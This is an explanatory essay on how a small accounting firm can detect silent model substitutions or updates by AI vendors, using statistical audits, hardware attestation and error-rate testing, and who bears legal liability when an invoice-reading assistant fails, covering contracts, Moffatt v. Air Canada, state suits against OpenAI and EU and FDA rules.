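Averages can hide a host that sends only a few requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The tester needs a copy of that model's weights. For each token in an answer, the copy gives the probability that it would have chosen that token, and the less probable the token, the greater the "surprise". An unusual word now and then is normal. The method therefore compares the surprise of the whole answer with what the model would produce if it were writing for itself:

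**z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation**

An answer with z above 3 counts as atypical. Mei and colleagues count the atypical answers among 200 and report a substitution if there are too many. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, the limit was seven.

Each simulated audit mixed real answers from another model into answers from the advertised one. The table shows how often the audits detected the substitution when each of the 200 requests had a 10% chance of going to the other model.

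| Model substituted for Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The method was very good at detecting a different developer's model and much worse at detecting the previous release. The previous release is probably the closer comparison for a user worried about silent updates, since a new version often resembles the one it replaces. The last two rows involve the same model, so the way a host serves a substitute can hide it almost completely.

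An audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took two to eight minutes on a specialised processor. But the method works only if the weights are public and the tester knows which model to expect, so it can't detect whether Anthropic or OpenAI has changed a private model. An accounting firm would probably have to pay someone else to run it.

### Why honest settings can look like substitution

An honest host may use a higher temperature than others, penalise repeated words, or add its own instructions to every request. A test that treats one configuration as the only correct one will wrongly flag honest hosts that use another.

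Mei and colleagues deal with this in two steps. Legitimate settings tend to make a whole batch of answers either more or less surprising, so the method first finds the temperature at which the batch looks normal. A substitute model's answers should still stand out after this adjustment. The researchers then run their own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the limit high enough that none of them would cause a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

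This worked well on real services. Across 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When they left out the configurations that penalise repetition, the rate for short answers from Qwen's own developer rose to 26.9%. But when Mei and colleagues gave the token-by-token test the same allowance for honest settings, it no longer detected any 10% substitution.

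The audits leave some judgements about honesty to the customer. One host openly adds its own instructions to customers' requests, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Hosts that stored the weights at very low precision passed almost every audit with short answers, though a customer might reasonably mind the low precision more than the added instructions.

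### What hardware attestation would add

All these tests use a model's answers to identify it, whereas hardware attestation would provide evidence from the computer that runs the model. The host loads the model into a protected part of the processor, which the host's other software can't read or alter. The processor computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software or weights changes, and signs it with a key that the host can't copy. A customer can then compare the hash with one that the developer or an auditor has published.

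This would catch a host that had tuned a substitute to pass every known test. It would also distinguish the previous release from the current one, since different weights produce a different hash even when the answers are similar. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced the rate of output by less than 3% on one Nvidia processor handling 64 requests at once, although the first word of each answer arrived about 16% later.

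Attestation requires the host's cooperation. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the systems for managing the keys do not yet exist at commercial scale for AI. Customers would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever set up the protected system. If the invoice assistant's harness ran on the seller's server, an attestation from the host wouldn't cover it. A matching hash would show only that the same model was running, which helps only a firm that already knows how well that model reads invoices.

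### When two systems count as the same

According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a claim such as "this assistant misreads 2% of totals" means both that somebody tested a system and got that result, and that people who use the same name today reach the same system. If they don't, the claim is "unbound", meaning that it may be true of some system, but nobody can tell which. Their example is xAI's Grok, which according to reports in December 2025 could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators demanded changes, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one replaced it.

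Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable if it leads to the same configuration throughout a given context, such as a period of time, a country or a group of users. A name could therefore be stable for one customer for a week but unstable for all customers over a year. They compare model names with the identifiers in Git, a program that stores successive versions of software. Git computes a hash from the contents of each version, so the hash can't refer to anything else. People can also attach a readable tag to a version, but the tag keeps referring to that version only because everyone agrees not to move it. A pinned model name is like a tag, while attestation would give customers something like the hash.

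Deciding which differences matter is harder. If every difference in hardware or serving software counted, even the most stable GPT-4o name might have referred to dozens of systems in two months, and almost no test result would apply for long. If only the weights counted, Claude would have been the same model throughout the serving faults of summer 2025, even for users whose answers had got worse. Ristea and Mavroudis count whatever may "materially affect the evaluated behavior". That seems right, but it means that two systems can be the same for one purpose and different for another. For example, a change in the assistant's tone matters to a firm that uses it to write to clients, but hardly matters to one that uses it to read totals.

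It also means the firm can't settle the question by defining what counts as a change. It often won't know whether a change affects how the assistant reads invoices until it has tested the assistant on some.

### What it costs to detect more errors

The most direct test is to check totals before and after a suspected update and compare the error rates. Suppose the rate rises from 2% to 4%, which would double the number of wrong totals in the books. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting this, known as 80% power, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If p is the old error rate and q the new one, the number of invoices it needs in each period is roughly

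**7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²**

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.04, the firm needs about 1,140 checked invoices from before the update and as many from after it. At 50 checks a month, each set would take almost two years to collect. The firm's existing 200 checks leave too much doubt about the old error rate to detect this change, however many new invoices it checks. Larger changes are easier to detect, and a rise from 2% to 12% would need only about 100 checked invoices from each period.

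Running the same invoices through the assistant both times would help. Staff would need to work out the correct totals only once, and the comparison would depend only on invoices where the result changed. If an update broke 2% of invoices and fixed none, about 400 invoices would give the same statistical power. The firm would need more if the update also fixed some, or if the assistant's answers varied from run to run.

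Comparing the wording of answers can reveal a change with far fewer cases than checking their accuracy, and nobody has to know the correct totals. When an assistant is right 98% of the time, most checks come out the same before and after an update, so only a few errors provide evidence of a change, while the wording of every answer can. Suppose a host sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model that misreads 12% of totals instead of 2%. The overall error rate rises only to 3%, and the firm would have to check about 3,800 invoices in each period to detect the increase. If the model's weights were public, Mei and colleagues' method could detect many such substitutes from 200 unchecked answers.

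But wording may change without affecting accuracy. An update that changed "The total is 1,200" to "Total: 1,200" would alter every answer and leave every figure correct. Another update could double the errors without changing the wording around them. The firm can therefore use a wording test to decide when to check more totals, but it still has to check them to find out whether the work has got worse.

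### How to discount an old record

When the firm learns of an update, from the seller or its own test, it can discount its old results by keeping only a fraction of them.

The firm began with Beta(1,24), the estimate based on the developer's reputation, and found 4 errors in 200 checks. If it gives those checks a quarter of their weight after the update, they count as 1 error in 50. Adding 1 wrong answer and 49 right ones to the starting estimate gives Beta(2,73), with a mean of 2.7%. The firm then checks 50 new invoices and finds 4 errors, which gives Beta(6,119), with a mean of 4.8%. If it had ignored the update and kept the whole record at full weight, its estimate would be 3.3%.

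| Share of the old checks kept | Estimate before new checks | Estimate after 4 errors in 50 new checks | Wrong totals expected in 2,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | 3.3% | 65 |
| Half | 2.4% | 4.0% | 80 |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 4.8% | 96 |
| None | 4.0% | 6.7% | 133 |

There is no formula for how much of its old record the firm should keep, and the answer depends partly on what the seller says about the change. A precise announcement lets the firm discount only the results the change affects, which it can't do if the seller announces only "various improvements". After a change to image handling, for example, the firm could keep its record for typed invoices and start again with photographs.

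The firm also has to decide whether to believe the seller's announcements, and its saved answers can help. If the seller has announced every change that the firm's tests detected, the firm has some reason to keep its whole record in a month with no announcement. If the tests have twice found a clear change that the seller denied or failed to mention, the lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence that the model is unchanged. Comparing test results with announcements is one of the few ways a small customer can check a company's honesty, although a false alarm could make an honest seller look dishonest.

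The seller won't announce some updates, and the firm's tests will miss some of those. The firm can allow for this by discounting its record a little every month. In the earlier example of an unnoticed update that raised the error rate to 10%, a firm that checked 50 invoices a month took 13 months to reach an estimate of 8%. If each month it had given its past checks 80% of their previous weight, it would have taken six. But its record would then never carry more weight than about 250 checks, even if the assistant never changed.

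## Who is accountable when the system fails

Some wrong totals will get past both the accounting firm's checks and its tests for updates. The firm should find out in advance who will bear the loss, because a company that has to pay for failures has a reason to prevent them. Accountability is therefore both a remedy and evidence of how reliable a system is likely to be.

Suppose the assistant reads 1,200 as 120,000 and a client loses the difference, 118,800. If the seller had to cover the whole loss, it could justify spending up to 118,800 to prevent the error. If the contract limits the seller's liability to a year's fees, at 100 a month, preventing the error is worth only 1,200 to the seller, plus whatever it would lose if the firm left.

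An offer to pay for errors can also reveal what a seller knows about its product. Suppose a seller charges 500 a month for an assistant that reads 2,000 invoices, and offers customers 10 for each wrong total. If 1% of the totals were wrong, the seller would pay out 200 and keep 300. If 10% were wrong, it would pay out 2,000 and lose 1,500. A seller that knows its assistant makes many errors would probably not make this offer. But the seller pays only for errors that customers find, so the offer is weaker evidence if few customers check.

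### A model of penalties and checks

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study how penalties and users' checks affect developers. It models populations of users and developers. Each developer is either safe, which costs extra, or unsafe, which brings a penalty representing fines and lawsuits. A user deals with the same developer for ten rounds and can pay to check whether it is safe.

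Users follow one of five strategies. Some always use the AI without checking, and some never use it. Others check every round and stop using the AI once they find it unsafe. The last two groups start the same way, but one checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, and the other does so after three unsafe ones.

The table gives average payoffs per round for one set of values from the paper. Safe AI is worth 4 to the user, unsafe AI does harm worth 0.8, and a check costs 0.1. The developer earns 4 when someone uses its AI, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1.

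| User's strategy | User, safe developer | Safe developer | User, unsafe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 | 3.50 | −0.80 | 3.90 |
| Never use | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three safe rounds | 3.95 | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three unsafe rounds | 3.90 | 3.50 | −0.13 | 0.39 |

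A developer earns more by being unsafe when users never check, because the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. When users do check, they leave an unsafe developer after one round out of ten, so the developer earns only 0.39.

People in the model gradually copy the most successful strategies, and Bashir and colleagues find three main long-run outcomes. In the first, nobody uses AI and developers are unsafe. This can persist whenever unsafe AI harms its users, however large the penalty, because a developer with no customers gains nothing by paying for safety. In the second, everyone uses unsafe AI, which can last only if the penalty is below the cost of safety and even unsafe AI is better for users than none. In the third, everyone uses safe AI, which they conclude happens when penalties exceed the cost of safety and users can still manage to check at least occasionally.

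The paper's simulations suggest that the condition on penalties is too strict. With a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, all the developers soon became safe as long as the cost of checking was low. When that cost was 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe, and when it was 1, users stopped using AI and developers stayed unsafe. Penalties can also partly replace checks, since using AI without checking became the most common strategy when the penalty was 1.

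The payoffs in the table show why easy checks are so effective. If all users adopt the AI and a share x of them never check it, an unsafe developer earns 3.9x + 0.39(1 − x) per round. A safe developer earns 3.50, which is more as long as x is below about 89%. Safety is therefore more profitable if at least about one user in nine checks. The others benefit without checking, so everyone is tempted to leave it to someone else, and if too many do, being unsafe becomes more profitable again.

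Other customers' complaints about the same assistant may help the accounting firm in this way, but they can't help with errors that only the firm's own suppliers' invoices cause.

The model leaves out some of the firm's main difficulties. A developer in it is safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so it can't earn a user's trust and then cut corners with a silent update. Each check gives a definite answer, and no hosts or wrappers stand between the developer and the user. Bashir and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume all users are alike, ignore unequal access to information about incidents, and represent regulators only by the size of the penalty. The payoffs are invented, so the figure of one in nine is weak evidence about any real market.

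In the model, penalties are also automatic whenever someone uses unsafe AI. In practice, a customer or an official has to notice the failure, identify the responsible company and have a legal claim against it.

### What the contract leaves

The firm's first claim is against whoever sold it the assistant, and the contract usually limits that claim severely. For example, in its terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI offered the service "as is", told users to check the output before relying on it, and limited its own liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Business contracts can be more generous, but a small accounting firm will probably have to accept the standard one.

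Most software companies limit their liability in their terms, so these limits aren't much evidence that a particular product is bad. But with such limits, the prospect of paying damages gives the seller little reason to prevent an expensive error. A seller that accepts more liability than its competitors gives better evidence of confidence in its product than one that only advertises its accuracy.

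### The company that deploys a chatbot

A user who never agreed to a software contract may have a stronger claim. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow applications after travel and refused a refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

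Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers held that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more accurate than another and shouldn't have had to compare them. He found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

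Moffatt didn't need to know who had trained the chatbot or who ran it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the technology, and this made no difference to the result. Members of the public who bring a claim against the company that deploys a system may therefore not need to trace who else was involved in building or running it.

The case is a weaker guide to disclaimers. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Another company with a clear disclaimer might do better, and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

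The accounting firm may be in Air Canada's position when it deals with its clients. If it files a wrong figure, it probably can't escape responsibility by blaming the assistant. Its claim against the seller would also be harder to make than Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. Moffatt had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, which was easier because the question was about the airline's own policy. The firm would have to explain why it relied on the assistant when it could have read the total on the invoice it had.

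### The states' suits against OpenAI

A government lawsuit can lead to much larger penalties than a customer's claim. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive on 1 June 2026. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation, so the total would depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation.

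The parties spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September, the federal court found that it had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

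Florida then asked for an order to halt development of OpenAI's models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports the attorney general's argument that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) says he filed the request on 28 September in the state court in Highlands County, where the case began. The request appears to be still pending.

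Eight more states took legal action against OpenAI in October: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). They are suing in their own state courts, mostly over alleged harm to children and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. All nine states' allegations remain unproved.

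The number of suits is a poor measure of ChatGPT's reliability, because the most widely used chatbot will attract more complaints than an obscure one with the same faults. The suits matter more for their effect on incentives. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A penalty of that size could easily exceed the cost of better safeguards, which is the comparison that matters in the game-theory model. But the states are concerned with children, medical advice and self-harm, so even a complete victory would give OpenAI little extra reason to make ChatGPT read invoices accurately.

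OpenAI also faces private suits, and in some it argues that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. If a court agreed, plaintiffs suing under product liability law would need another basis for their claims.

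### Product liability in the European Union

The same argument would fail under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which expressly makes software a product. It covers products that companies first supply in the Union after 8 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. If a company launched an online assistant in 2025 and has updated it every week since, courts may have to decide when it became a new product.

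Claimants under the directive must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice about the directive's publication, notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

Suppose a company sells an app that reads prescription labels, using a model it rents from a developer. The model misreads a dose and a customer falls ill. The company counts as the manufacturer if it put its name on the app and presented itself as the maker, even if it wrote none of the software. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the app's design or the app company's instructions. The customer can claim the full amount from either, and neither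 can disclaim liability.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. So whoever changes the label-reading app without telling users will usually be liable for any harm the change causes.

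The customer would find it very hard to prove what a model did on a particular day in March. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A customer who can't tell who made the app can ask the shop or website that sold it. In most cases, the seller becomes liable if it doesn't name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

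None of this helps the accounting firm recover the cost of a wrong total. Under the European Union's directive, only individuals can bring these claims, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. An individual client couldn't recover a purely financial loss under it either. Both would have to rely on contracts and other national laws.

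### When a company takes on the provider's duties

The European Union's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone is harmed. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The provider, normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must manage risks, keep technical documentation and test for accuracy.

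Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract may allocate the duties differently. When another company becomes the provider, the original provider generally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

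An assistant that only reads invoice totals isn't high-risk, so these duties don't apply to its seller. But if the accounting firm began uploading job applications for the assistant to rank, it might become the provider of a high-risk system and take on these duties itself, without having written any software.

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk duties yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. A seller that advertises compliance in December 2026 is therefore describing its preparations for these duties.

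Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines from that year, the rule of thumb is that a company modifying somebody else's model counts as the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. By Cursor's figures, turning Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 took about three times as much computing power as training the base model, or about nine times the threshold. Merely renaming Kimi K2.5 would fall far below it. A company that crosses the threshold has these duties only for its modification.

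### Stating changes in advance

Both European laws leave a company some freedom to update its system, and the AI Act exempts certain changes that the provider planned and documented from the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application, which would be slow and expensive for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since a 2022 change in the law, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

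The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes a plan with three parts. The maker first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will make and test each one, including what data it will use, what results the new version must achieve and how it will tell users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

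For example, the maker of software that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it on more photographs of dark skin. It could promise to release the new version only if tests on photographs not used in training show that it misses no more cancers than the old one on any skin tone. A doctor who relied on the old version would then know which improvements to expect and what standard each had to meet. The plan wouldn't cover changing the software to detect a different disease.

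The plan addresses several problems with silent updates. The user learns about the change, the maker can't invent a convenient test afterwards, and an outside body has approved the standard in advance. But the plan can protect only against the failures its tests measure. The update in the earlier example, which handled photographed invoices better but missed deposits, would have passed under a plan that required only a lower overall error rate.

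No agency requires such a plan for an invoice assistant, but the accounting firm could ask the seller to put a simple one in the contract. The seller might agree to test any new model against the old one on the same 2,000 invoices, switch only if errors didn't rise for typed, photographed or part-paid invoices, and send the results to its customers. A seller whose host can replace the model without notice could not honestly promise this, so the firm would learn something from the seller's answer about the companies the seller depends on.

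### What the invoice firm can claim

If the firm buys the assistant directly from the developer, and the developer also hosts it, the developer can't blame a misread total on somebody else's model, servers or instructions. The firm's dated record of checked totals would be useful evidence, especially if the developer later publicly reported a fault on those days. The firm would still probably recover no more than the contract's limit. Losing one accounting firm may hardly matter to a large developer, so its main reason to improve is that many customers might leave over the same fault.

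If the firm buys a wrapper, its contract is with the seller, and it usually has no contractual claim against the developer or host. The firm should check whether the contract excuses the seller when one of its suppliers fails, because such a clause could cover most of the ways the assistant might go wrong. The seller may also be too small to pay a large claim, and its own contract with the developer probably limits what it can recover from the developer. But if reading invoices is the seller's whole business, it has much more to lose from wrong totals than a developer with millions of customers, and may be more willing to pay compensation for each error or agree to a plan for updates.

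A firm that buys from an anonymous reseller has nobody it can realistically sue, because most such services have no verifiable legal identity. The states' consumer laws are of little use for the same reason. In the game-theory model, this amounts to a penalty of zero. Customers' checks work in the model because an unsafe developer loses nine of its ten rounds of business, but they do much less to deter a reseller that can close and reopen under another name. If it can replace each departing customer with a new one, it earns 4 in every round by cheating and 3.50 by being honest, however carefully its customers check. The accounting firm still has to answer to its own clients for the totals.
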